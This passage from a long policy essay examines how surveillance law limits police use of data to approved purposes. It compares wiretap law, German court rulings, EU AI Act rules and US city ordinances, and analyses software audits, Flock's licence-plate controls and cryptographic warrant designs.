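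Granick and colleagues, most of whom worked for civil liberties groups, are much more critical of the Act. They point out that wiretaps rose from a few hundred in 1968 to thousands a year, and that the safeguards have weakened. Appeals courts do not require police to exhaust other methods first. In California in 2018, one series of wiretaps intercepted 1,739 people's communications, but only 345 of them received notice. The official totals may also be too low, because four phone companies published figures that added up to three times as many wiretaps.

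The Act's exclusion rule has weakened too. Some appeals courts admit evidence from an unlawful wiretap if officers acted in good faith. The Supreme Court created that exception for other searches 16 years after Congress passed the Act. When Congress extended the Act to electronic communications in 1986, it left them out of the exclusion rule after discussions with the Justice Department. A defendant can try to exclude unlawfully intercepted electronic messages under the Constitution, but not under the Act.

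A federal commission that reviewed the Act in 1976 was more positive. Its majority concluded that the procedures had effectively limited the invasion of privacy, and that wiretaps would be useful against crimes not then on the list. A substantial minority disagreed, and thought that wiretapping had discouraged police from using traditional methods. The majority's findings help to explain why lists grow, since adding another offence looks safer when the safeguards seem to work.

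### Could police lawfully collect the data again?

Under German constitutional law, whether police may reuse data for a new purpose depends on whether they could lawfully have collected it afresh for that purpose. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) calls this the principle of "hypothetical recollection".

The test applies only when the purpose changes. The same authority may generally use its existing data as leads if it is doing the same task to protect the same interests. A new purpose must concern crimes as serious as those that justified the original collection, or dangers to interests of similar weight. The data must also give police a specific reason to investigate further in that case. Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

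If police lawfully tap a phone in a murder inquiry and overhear plans for a second killing, they may use the recording to investigate that crime, because they could have obtained a wiretap for it. If they overhear someone admit to dumping rubbish, they may not use the recording to investigate the dumping, because no judge could have approved a wiretap for that.

The EU's compatibility test depends partly on what people would expect to happen to their data, while the German test depends more on how intrusive the original collection was. In effect, a seriousness threshold still applies when the data is passed on, so a second agency can't avoid it by obtaining the data from the first.

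The test gives little protection to data that police can collect easily. An officer can take a witness's name for almost any offence, so almost any later use would pass the test. But software that links millions of such records can reveal far more about a person than any single record does. The court dealt with this problem in its 2023 ruling.

### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

The states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let police link separate databases and search them together to prevent serious crimes. Hamburg's police had not used the power, but Hesse's police used it thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform that runs on Palantir's Gotham software.

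The court held that automated analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. Purpose limitation alone may therefore be too weak a safeguard. How much more the constitution requires depends on what the law allows police to do:

- **Far-reaching analysis**, with few limits on data or methods, needs an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty.
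- **Less intrusive analysis** can serve to prevent crimes of considerable, but lesser, gravity if there is an identifiable danger. If the interests at stake are especially weighty, a weaker sign of danger may be enough.
- **Tightly restricted analysis**, which reveals no more than officers could realistically find by slower manual work, may need only to respect purpose limitation.

Both states had allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring an identifiable danger. Their laws placed almost no limits on which data police could include, so a victim or bystander could appear in the results. The laws also did not rule out self-learning systems or predictions about how dangerous someone was.

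The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so it was no defence that software capable of unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This matters for AI because a legislature that approves "data analysis" while the software is weak may find a few years later that it has approved something much more powerful.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023, under strict conditions. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the state. They had to explain this in writing for every use and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover officers and other highly intrusive sources.

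### What German legislators did next

The ruling led to more police data analysis laws, which Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes as a wave of federal and state legislation. In nearly three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' use of information, the court had likewise asked legislators to fix the law instead of rejecting the tool outright. Legislators can therefore use each ruling as guidance for drafting the next law.

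Hesse amended its law in 2023. GFF, the civil rights group that had helped bring the first case, challenged the new version in June 2024, arguing that it let the police set essential rules themselves. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, that case is still pending, as is one against Bavaria, whose police used a Palantir system for at least a year with no legal basis. North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear GFF's complaint about that state, whose police may still use Gotham.

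Critics think the new laws repeat old faults. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) object to vague wording and open-ended methods in Hesse's revised law. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the court gave them, especially limits on which databases police may include. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) argues that the problem starts before any search, when police merge records on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool with no time limits on storage.

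Bills before the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, would extend automated analysis to two federal agencies, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, according to Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reported that members first debated the wider package of digital powers on 8 July 2026. The government has told the Bundestag that it has not yet decided which analysis software to buy for the two agencies.

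The German test has been better at restricting use to serious purposes than at limiting the number of users. Applying it is also slow. Hesse created its power in 2018, and the court ruled five years later, after police had used the platform many thousands of times. The case against the replacement law has already taken more than two years.

### Germany's toll data ban

Germany has a much blunter rule for lorry tolls, which it has charged on motorways since 2005. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. The pictures could also help police trace people, but the toll law allows them to be used only for running the toll. It also forbids anyone to pass on, use or seize the data under any other law.

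In 2003, a local German court let police obtain toll data in a criminal case. The Bundestag then closed this gap in the law by explicitly banning the seizure of toll data.

Germany's ban on police use of toll data faced its hardest test between 2008 and 2013, when someone fired more than 700 shots at vehicles on German motorways, mostly at lorries. The head of the Federal Criminal Police Office complained that investigators could not use the data. They set up their own licence plate readers along the routes instead, and caught a lorry driver in 2013. Politicians have proposed opening the toll data to police several times, but the ban stayed in place when the toll was extended to all federal trunk roads in 2018, and again when the toll law underwent another major change in 2023, almost two decades after the ban began.

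Under this rule, no crime is serious enough to give police access to the toll records, so officers don't have to interpret a purpose or weigh one crime against another. That makes the rule easy to enforce, but it can hinder investigations of serious crimes like the motorway shootings. It also protects only the toll records. In 2021, Germany gave police a separate power to search for suspects with their own plate readers, so the surveillance spread even though the toll records stayed closed.

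### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a closed list of purposes with a seriousness threshold and prior authorisation. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
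3. Finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of listed crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The listed crimes include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary burglary or shoplifting. A British watchlist like those used in Croydon would therefore probably be too broad. The EU would have to pass new legislation to add a crime to the list, because the European Commission can't do so alone.

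A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it can choose stricter rules.

Germany has been moving towards using live facial recognition. In July 2026, taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had voted for a bill to let the Federal Police compare biometric data in real time. Because of a mishap in that vote, the bill needed a second one. Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported that a roll-call vote without debate was scheduled for 25 September. The bill passed, and the upper house approved it the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's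 *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

The civil liberties group Statewatch criticises the Act's exceptions as wide, and the text partly supports this. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat could justify cameras at almost any large event, and drug trafficking covers a great many cases. The ban does not cover border control areas, and national security work falls outside the Act. Police can also search recorded footage under looser rules than those for live cameras.

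Defenders of the Act can reply that police may use live recognition only to confirm the identity of specific people they are looking for, within set limits of time and place, and with approval from outside the force. That is a good answer to the worry about untargeted searches, provided the outside authority is willing to refuse, but it does not address the worry about recorded footage, which will often show the same people in the same street.

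### When an AI system's purpose changes

The Act also deals with changes of purpose more generally. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Some purposes, including several in policing, make a system high-risk. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools regularly fall into this category.

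Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. For example, if a police force adapted a general-purpose model to judge the reliability of evidence, the force would have to manage the risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and have it assessed. The original developer would have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

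This is one of the few rules that treat a new purpose as almost equivalent to a new product. It covers a move into a high-risk category much better than a move from serious to minor uses within one. If the provider describes the purpose as "supporting criminal investigations", for example, police can move from using the tool on murders to using it on shoplifting without changing that purpose.

The Act's ban on live facial recognition, with its exceptions, has applied since 2 February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as policing. The rules on changed purposes depend on those duties, so there has been little chance to test whether they work.

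### City surveillance ordinances in the United States

More than 20 US cities and counties have passed ordinances to bring surveillance under local democratic control. Typically, a police department must publish a policy for each surveillance tool and get the council's approval in public before it buys or uses the tool. It must then report on the tool's use each year. Some cities also ban particular tools, most often facial recognition.

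Police have sometimes avoided bans on facial recognition by having others run the searches. San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches despite a similar ban.

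New Orleans police evaded the city's limits on facial recognition for about two years. The city banned the technology in 2020 but relaxed the ban two years later to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes, with regular reports to the council. In 2025, The Washington Post revealed that officers had received live alerts from a private camera network. Some of the resulting arrests were for non-violent offences, and police had left the cases out of their reports. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

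Formal compliance can also achieve little. New York's 2020 law requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance tools but not to seek approval for them. The city's inspector general for the police found in 2022 that many of the policies were too general to show how officers used particular tools. San Diego's council loosened its ordinance in 2024, less than two years after adopting it, when officials struggled to review all the tools the city already had.

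These ordinances have had some effect. Oakland's residents used public meetings to shrink their city's surveillance centre even before the city had an ordinance, and an ordinance makes such debate routine. But no one has systematically counted how often departments comply, and journalists and campaigners who went looking for violations found most of the known ones.

A city ordinance binds only the city's own departments, so federal immigration agents can scan faces on a street where local police may not. A city has more influence over data it collects itself and can restrict sharing, as Olympia and Mount Vernon did with their licence-plate data. This protection depends on the supplier applying the sharing settings correctly, so a city can most reliably keep data from federal agencies by not collecting it.

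### Comparing the designs

| Design | Example | What follows a breach | How it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | US Wiretap Act | Courts can exclude phone evidence, with exceptions | The list has grown greatly, but drug cases still dominate |
| Seriousness threshold | Six-month sentence rule for English and Welsh councils | Surveillance loses its legal cover | In force since 2012 |
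| Prior authorisation | Court orders for Maryland's phone trackers | Courts can exclude evidence unless police acted in good faith | Police go to a judge, but for any offence |
| Exclusion of evidence alone | Federal wiretaps before 1968 | Prosecutors lose the evidence | Agents kept tapping for intelligence |
| Test for reuse | German hypothetical recollection | The court can strike down the law | The test survives, but more police forces analyse data |
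| Ban on reuse | German toll data | Police cannot lawfully obtain the data | Lasted almost two decades to 2023, despite pressure |
| List, threshold and authorisation | EU rules on live facial recognition | Police must delete results if refused approval | Too new to judge |
| Local council approval | US city ordinances | Varies by city | Patchy, with several known evasions |

The toll ban and the British threshold are the clearest cases of limits that have held. An outsider can apply either without guessing an officer's motives, since the toll ban excludes every police use and anyone can look up an offence's maximum sentence. Terms such as "proportionate" and "legitimate policing purpose" are far more open to argument.

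The agency that wants the data can't change these rules by itself. By contrast, the Home Office widened its immigration watchlist by issuing a new policy, and the Justice Department did much the same with wiretaps in 1931. Changing the toll ban or the council threshold takes legislation, and the constitution also protects the German test. But requiring legislation is not enough, since Congress kept adding offences to the wiretap list.

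Legal limits may also be more likely to hold when police have another way to deal with serious cases. The motorway investigators could set up their own cameras, and a council that discovers a serious crime can call the police. Without those alternatives, a dramatic case might have ended the limit. A limit can therefore last partly because the surveillance it forbids has moved elsewhere.

Two clear successes are a small sample, and they stand out because they lasted. They may have lasted because nobody with enough influence wanted to put dog owners under surveillance or read toll records badly enough to get the law changed. Researchers would need to compare these rules with similar limits that legislatures later repealed to find out whether their design made the difference, and nobody has compiled a list of those repealed limits.

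## Can software tell one purpose from another?

Germany's toll operator can refuse every police request for data without knowing the reason for it. A licence plate network, however, has to allow some police searches and stop others, even though the searches may be identical. Suppose an officer enters a plate to find out where a car has spent each night for the past month. In a murder inquiry, the list of places may show where a suspect is sleeping, but the same search and the same list could be used in a school enrolment check to show that a family lives outside the district.

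A proper search and an improper one differ in how the officer plans to use the answer, which the database doesn't record. Software can prompt officers for their reasons, or compare what they do with what someone with a proper reason would do.

### Asking for a reason

Ordinary access control decides which people may open which records. Purpose-based access control also labels the records with the purposes they may be used for. Byun, Bertino and Li set out an early version in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2004). Byun and Li followed it with a journal article, *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems* (2008).

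In the 2004 design, each piece of data has an "intended purpose" and each request has an "access purpose". The purposes form a tree, with the most general at the top. Whoever labels the data lists some purposes as allowed and may list others as prohibited. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree, while prohibiting one also prohibits everything above and below it. If a purpose is both allowed and prohibited, the prohibition applies.

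For a plate network, the tree might start with "any use" and divide into "criminal investigation", which covers homicide, theft and noise, and "administration", which covers school enrolment. If a town allows criminal investigation but prohibits noise investigations, the results for each request are as follows.

| Purpose the officer gives | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Allowed | It comes under criminal investigation |
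| Noise | Refused | The town has prohibited it |
| School enrolment | Refused | The town has not allowed it |
| Criminal investigation | Refused | It is broad enough to include noise |

The last row is the most useful one for police work. Officers often give "investigation" as their whole reason for a plate search, and this design would require a more specific one. The check also takes little computing, because comparing a request with a label needs only two very simple operations. The labels can apply to a whole table or to a single entry, so a town could protect some drivers' records more strictly than others.

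All this depends on knowing the access purpose. In the 2004 design, users state it themselves, which Byun and colleagues concede requires "complete trust on the users". They mention that a database could instead tie each program to one purpose or infer the purpose from the circumstances. If someone in the shipping department uses a particular program to look up a customer's address during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping.

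*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005), a follow-up, describes a way to check the stated purpose against the user's job. For instance, a company can let only certain marketing staff give "service updates" as a purpose, and only at certain times or on certain machines.

Limiting users to the purposes their jobs involve works well when a job has few purposes. It would stop a payroll clerk from giving a murder investigation as the reason for a search. It would do little in a small police department, where the same officers handle homicides and noise complaints. A detective who may search for homicide suspects can also enter "homicide" as the reason for looking up a former romantic partner.

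### When is an action for a purpose?

The other approach ignores what people say and looks at what they do. Tschantz, Datta and Wing defined acting for a purpose mathematically in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), and presented the work at a conference as *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). Their main example is a hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to the doctor's own private practice. The doctor may have sent it to reach a diagnosis or to make money, but an auditor can see only that the doctor sent it.

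Their answer is that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that serves the purpose as well as possible. They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices whose results are partly down to chance. It has five parts:

- **States** are the situations a person can be in.
- **Actions** are what the person can do, including nothing.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance that an action in one state leads to each other state.
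- **Rewards** are numbers for how well an action in a given state serves the purpose. Each purpose has its own set.
- **A discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

A strategy, σ, names the action to take in every state. Its value from state q is the reward for its first action plus the discounted average value of whatever may come next:

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q′) V(σ, q′)

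Here r is the reward, and t(q′) is the probability that taking action σ(q) in state q leads to the next state, q′. The best strategies are those with the highest value.

A best strategy can still contain pointless actions. Sending the X-ray again after the doctor has made the diagnosis achieves nothing, but it also does no harm, so the strategy can still be among the best. Tschantz and colleagues therefore exclude any best strategy with redundant steps, meaning steps the person could drop without losing anything. They do not require each action to be necessary. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, consulting the first is not necessary, but it is still for the purpose of diagnosis.

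### A stolen car, with invented numbers

Suppose a police department lets officers search plate cameras only to recover stolen cars, and requires them to try the town's cameras before searching nationwide. An owner reports a theft. The town's cameras have a 70% chance of locating the car. If they fail, a nationwide search has a 50% chance. Sending a patrol to a car the cameras have located earns a reward of 10, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

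If the town's cameras have located the car, sending a patrol at once is worth 10. Searching nationwide first delays the patrol by a step and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best plan is to send the patrol at once.

If the town's cameras have found nothing, searching nationwide is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. Giving up is worth 0, so the best plan is to search.

Suppose an auditor looks at two officers. Officer A located the car on the town's cameras but searched nationwide anyway. None of the best plans for recovering the car includes that search, so the auditor concludes that A broke the rule. Officer B did what the best plan requires, searching the town first, then nationwide, and stopping when neither search found the car.

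But B may have had another purpose. Perhaps a school doubts the address given by the family that owns the car, and B used the theft report as cover to find out where the family usually parks at night. The best plan for that purpose is also to search the town first, as the rule requires, and then nationwide. B's actions fit both purposes, so the audit is inconclusive.

In general, the auditor compares everything the officer could have done to produce this log with everything that someone following a best plan for the permitted purpose might do. If the two sets of behaviour do not overlap, the officer broke the rule. If they do, the officer may have obeyed it or may have had another purpose that fits equally well. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied, but they point out that a person whose actions fit the permitted purpose is at least doing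 the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

The logic reverses for a rule that bans one purpose, such as "not for school checks". If the officer's actions could not have come from a best plan for a school check, the officer obeyed; otherwise, the auditor can't be sure. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on actions that fit a banned purpose and no permitted one. That would point them to Officer A, whose extra search makes sense for a school check but not for recovering the car.

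They also give an algorithm for the comparison. It first looks for logged actions that are worth no more than doing nothing, such as another search after the owner has the car back. It then calculates the value of the best plan twice, once with any actions allowed and once with the logged actions required. For Officer A, from the moment the cameras locate the car, the unrestricted plan is worth 10 and the plan with the logged actions is worth 9, so the extra search was not part of any best plan.

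### What the auditor would need to know

An auditor could not catch Officer A from Flock's search logs, because the logs don't record what each search found. Officers A and B would leave the same two entries, a town search followed by a nationwide one, and one innocent explanation for those entries is enough to make the audit inconclusive. Adding the result of each search to the log would help more than adding another box for the officer's reason.

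The auditor also needs a realistic model of police work. In the example, Officer A might have searched again because the first sighting was blurred, which would be good practice. The example's model has no state for a blurred sighting, so A looks guilty. Someone would have to write and defend a realistic model for each type of investigation, with probabilities that few departments have measured.

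Without the rule about searching the town first, the model's best plan would be to search nationwide immediately. If that search includes the town's cameras, it has an 85% chance of success and is worth 7.65, compared with 7.52 for starting in town. The widest available search scores highest because the model includes a penalty for delay but none for invading the driver's privacy. A department could add a penalty for intrusive searches, but it would have to decide how large to make it.

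The method also assumes that the person plans perfectly and has one purpose, but people make mistakes and often want several things at once. An officer may want to recover a car and also be curious about its owner. Tschantz and colleagues extend the method to some cases of mixed purposes, but say they cannot go further because current knowledge of how people plan is limited.

Software can still do much of an auditor's work. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks logs against US privacy rules for medical and financial records. The algorithm checks conditions such as timing automatically and leaves questions about purposes and beliefs to other methods.

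### The controls Flock announced in August 2026

On 13 August 2026, Flock promised new controls for its licence plate network. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, said that by the end of the year police would have to enter a case code for every search, except in emergencies. An administrator at the police department would review every emergency search. Cities would be able to choose which offences other agencies could search their cameras for.

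Langley also said that by the end of the year all police customers would have to adopt Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for abnormal searches. More than a third had already done so voluntarily. Flock would also automatically suspend users whose activity met set criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator had reviewed it.

These controls add to a menu of offence types that Flock introduced in December 2025. Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*, explains that officers must choose at least one offence before they can search, and must type a reason if they choose "Other".

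Each control checks something, but also relies on something that the software does not check.

| Control | What the software checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Case code | The officer entered one | The search has to do with that case |
| Emergency exception | The officer declared an emergency | The emergency was real, unless an administrator looks into it |
| Offence menu | The officer chose an offence | The officer chose the true one |
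| Offence filter | The camera owner allows searches for that offence | The officer chose the true one |
| Audit Assistance | The search is unusual for that agency | The agency's usual searches are proper |
| Lockout | The user's activity meets the criteria for abnormal behaviour | The administrator reviews it honestly |

The case code has the most potential because it refers to something outside Flock's system. Software could confirm that the code exists in the department's records, which would stop officers from making one up. It could also check whether the plate appears in the case file. That would stop many personal searches, but it would also delay detectives who have just learned of a new car. Langley's announcement mentions neither check.

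The offence filter fills a gap in Flock's controls. According to Senator Wyden's office, which was looking into the company, Flock's customers could already make their own officers choose from a list of reasons, but had no control over the reasons that officers elsewhere gave when searching their cameras. The filter works like purpose-based access control and has the same weakness. It will stop an officer who selects immigration, but not one who selects theft to hide an immigration search.

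Audit Assistance is better suited to catching an individual's misconduct than a department's. It flags searches "outside an agency's typical usage", according to the company's press release, carried by Police Magazine as *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). Techlicious gives the example of an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Flagging that pattern could well expose a stalker. But school residency checks made up over half of the searches by Buford's school police, so another one would look typical there. The tool could catch the first officer to try a new use but miss that use once it became routine, which is when downward migration matters most.

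One of the August changes does not depend on the purpose of a search. Flock cut the default retention period for plate data from 30 days to seven, though detectives can save particular records for longer if they need them for an active investigation. A search now can't show where a car was three weeks ago unless the record was saved, whatever reason the officer gives. Langley said that more than 90% of searches without a full plate already take place within a week. Someone tracking a former partner usually knows the full plate, so the figure leaves out most of those searches.

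The shorter period is optional for existing customers. It therefore protects drivers only in towns that are new to Flock or choose to switch.

### What the critics said

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, answered Flock point by point on the day of the announcement. According to ACLU (2026), Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 to block searches for forbidden reasons, such as abortion in states that protect it. Officers found they could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". The ACLU argues that the menu is no improvement, because it gives officers a list of acceptable answers and they can pick one whether or not it is true.

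It is less critical of the seven-day limit, which it calls a possible step in the right direction, though it says 48 hours would be better. It warns that the exception for active investigations could undo the limit if a search preserves all the data it covers, rather than only the records police need as evidence.

EFF (2026) also thinks the shorter retention period is the most important change, and expects officers to find the filters and lockouts easier to get around. It repeats its call for warrants and points out that Flock could reverse the changes if police start moving to other suppliers. The Institute for Justice (2026) calls the changes "window dressing" and says reviews achieve little when reviewers are short-staffed, as it says they are in Norfolk, Virginia.

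Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into Flock later that month. He told Langley that the company's own policies were "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That overlooks state laws that restrict plate readers, but it is close to the truth where no such law exists.

Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management, for *Clocking Flock*, that supervisors should check officers' stated reasons against case records and audit searches at random times. He said they should pay particular attention to searches not linked to a case and to searches for plates belonging to officers' relatives or former partners. He thinks the certainty that someone will read the logs deters misuse more than the severity of the punishment does.

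The best answer to the objection that officers can lie is that a false reason is more dangerous to them than a vague one if someone later checks it against the case file. "Investigation" is hard to disprove, but an officer who enters the number of a burglary case unrelated to the licence plate they searched leaves written evidence of a lie. Requiring case codes could therefore do some good if supervisors check some of them, even though software can't tell whether they are true.

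Some of the promised controls were not yet in place by late September. In a letter to Hawley, reported in TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026), Flock said that the offence menu was in use, that case numbers would become compulsory by the end of the year and that it was still developing the lockout. Flock also said that it kept no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", because its customers decide whether a search was justified.

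### Why most alarms could be false

Nobody can say how well Audit Assistance works, because there is no count of confirmed misuse. The ACLU notes that it might catch 95% of offenders or 5%, and that no independent evaluator has tested it. Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms, because most searches are probably legitimate.

In a hypothetical case, 1% of 100,000 searches are improper, and a detector flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

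| | Improper searches | Proper searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flags, or about 31%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of proper searches, but there are 99 times as many proper searches as improper ones.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is and on how often the detector flags proper searches. These figures are also invented, and all of them are based on the assumption that the detector catches 90% of improper searches.

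| Share of searches that are improper | Proper searches wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% |

A detector whose flags are right 31% of the time is still useful for choosing what to review, because only one in 100 searches picked at random would be improper. But reviewing the flags takes staff time. Norfolk's police ran about 115,000 searches a year, which at the rates in the first example would produce about 3,300 flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 550 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of one person's full-time work. If the department has nobody to do that, the flags will go unread, as the logs did.

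Suspending people automatically is riskier. If one flag triggered a suspension, 69% of the suspensions in the first example would be for proper searches. Waiting for a second flag would help a great deal in theory. Suppose an officer searches for the same car twice, and the searches are either both proper or both improper, with the same 1% chance of being improper. If the detector's errors on the two searches are independent and it flags both, they are improper about 95% of the time.

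The detector would often repeat a mistake across similar searches. Norfolk officers searched nearly 900 times for a driver who had struck a colleague. If one of those searches looked abnormal, the rest probably would too, and a lockout could interrupt an urgent pursuit. Flock's announcement does not include the criteria for its lockout, so outsiders can't yet tell how it would treat such a case.

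### Tying access to a court order

Flock can change its controls at any time, and a police administrator can approve a colleague's search. Cryptography can remove some of these decisions from their control.

One design encrypts every record, with a separate key for each plate and day. The police hold the encrypted records but not the keys. To read a record, they need a judge's digitally signed order that names the plate and the dates. An independent key holder verifies the signature, releases only the keys that the order covers and logs the release. Several organisations can each hold part of every key, so that none can open a record alone. Kroll, Felten and Boneh proposed protocols of this kind in *Secure Protocols for Accountable Warrant Execution* (2014).

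This guarantees that nobody can read a record without a signed order, provided that the key holders don't conspire and nobody kept an unencrypted copy. It is a much stronger guarantee than a required text box, but it leaves the judge to assess the purpose. The Baltimore judge who approved the search for Kerron Andrews's phone signed a real order, on an application that did not explain what the police would do. In that case, the encryption would have worked as designed and released the data.

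Requiring an order for every search would also slow police down. The delay would matter less for historical tracking, where EFF wants a warrant anyway, than for an alert about a car that has just driven off with a child inside. An emergency key would solve that problem, but someone would then have to check how police used it.

### Counts that outsiders can verify

Other designs leave the decision to the authorities but make their records hard to falsify. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-part design of this kind for secret surveillance orders in US federal courts.

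Judges, police and companies publish a "commitment" for each step they take. This string of characters reveals nothing about the order, but it lets outsiders tell if the sender later changes the underlying record. Participants then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. For example, a company could prove that the data it handed over matched a judge's order without naming the customer.

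Finally, the courts jointly calculate national totals without showing one another their own figures. Suppose three courts issued 12, 7 and 30 orders. Each court splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two.

| | Goes to court A | Goes to court B | Goes to court C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From court A | 20 | −15 | 7 | 12 |
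| From court B | −4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| From court C | 11 | 3 | 16 | 30 |
| Sum that each court publishes | 27 | −6 | 28 | 49 |

The three published sums add up to 49, the correct total, and none of them reveals any court's own figure. Real systems use much larger random numbers so that the pieces reveal nothing about the original.

A design like this could expose discrepancies such as the gap between phone companies' wiretap figures and the official US total. If both the courts and the companies had to commit to every order, an order that only one side recorded would show up as an unmatched commitment. But the guarantee covers only what people enter. If an official never records a search, the system can't detect it unless the company that ran the search records it independently. And if an officer labels a school check as a theft inquiry, the system will count it as one, and the count will still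 pass verification.

For plate searches, Flock could do something simpler and replace each name and plate number in camera owners' logs with a code that stays the same from one entry to the next. It now removes them and defends this on the ground of "officer safety", according to Have I Been Flocked. With codes, anyone reading the logs could see that one officer had searched for the same car 400 times without learning the officer's name or the plate number. Flock would have to generate the codes with a secret key, because otherwise a computer could try every possible plate until it found the one that produced a given code.

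### Data that only one model can use

Some recent research restricts which AI model can make use of data. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) describes a way to alter an image so that one chosen model can still interpret it and others mostly fail. The first layer of a neural network barely responds to certain changes in its input, and the method makes large changes of that kind for the chosen model. These changes have little effect on the chosen model but disrupt the others, which respond to different features of an image. The method works without retraining any of the models.

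The paper gives a mathematical limit on how much the changes can affect the chosen model and a measure of how much they disrupt other models. Ye and Wang's *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) does something similar for training, with images that only an authorised network can learn from. Neither method protects an original image that someone has already copied.

A town could use this to share street images that a plate reader can interpret but a facial recognition system can't. That would rule out one type of surveillance without anyone having to judge an officer's motives. But it would not distinguish the murder inquiry from the school enrolment check, because the authorised plate reader would read the plate for both. The restriction would be even weaker if the authorised model were general-purpose, since it might also describe the driver and summarise the car's movements.

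## Can AI developers hold customers to agreed uses?

A town that wants its licence-plate cameras to recognise faces usually has to buy new software, which gives its council a chance to object. A police department that already has a general-purpose model can put it to a new use by typing a different instruction. Free upgrades like the one in Volokh's street camera example are rare with most equipment, but language models fit the example quite well.

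### Assistants for police

Police already buy assistants built on such models. Mark43, a software company that serves more than 300 public safety agencies, sells one tool that drafts officers' reports from dispatch records and body camera footage, and another that summarises cases for investigators. Dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating them, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Other companies sell tools that search footage and case files. Montgomery County, Maryland, whose police said they reserved their phone tracker for violent felonies, is exploring AI for non-emergency calls, translation, transcription and report writing.

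These are mostly clerical jobs, and doing them faster leaves officers more time for other work. But a model that can summarise the reports on one burglary can also, under the same licence and login, go through five years of reports and list everyone officers have met at a particular house.

It does need access to five years of reports, so an assistant's data connections matter at least as much as its abilities. An assistant that can open only one case file can't tell an officer where a car spent the night. Arkansas is developing a cloud platform to connect police data from across the state and support AI analysis. A council that wants to control an assistant's uses should probably focus more on connections like that than on the choice of model.

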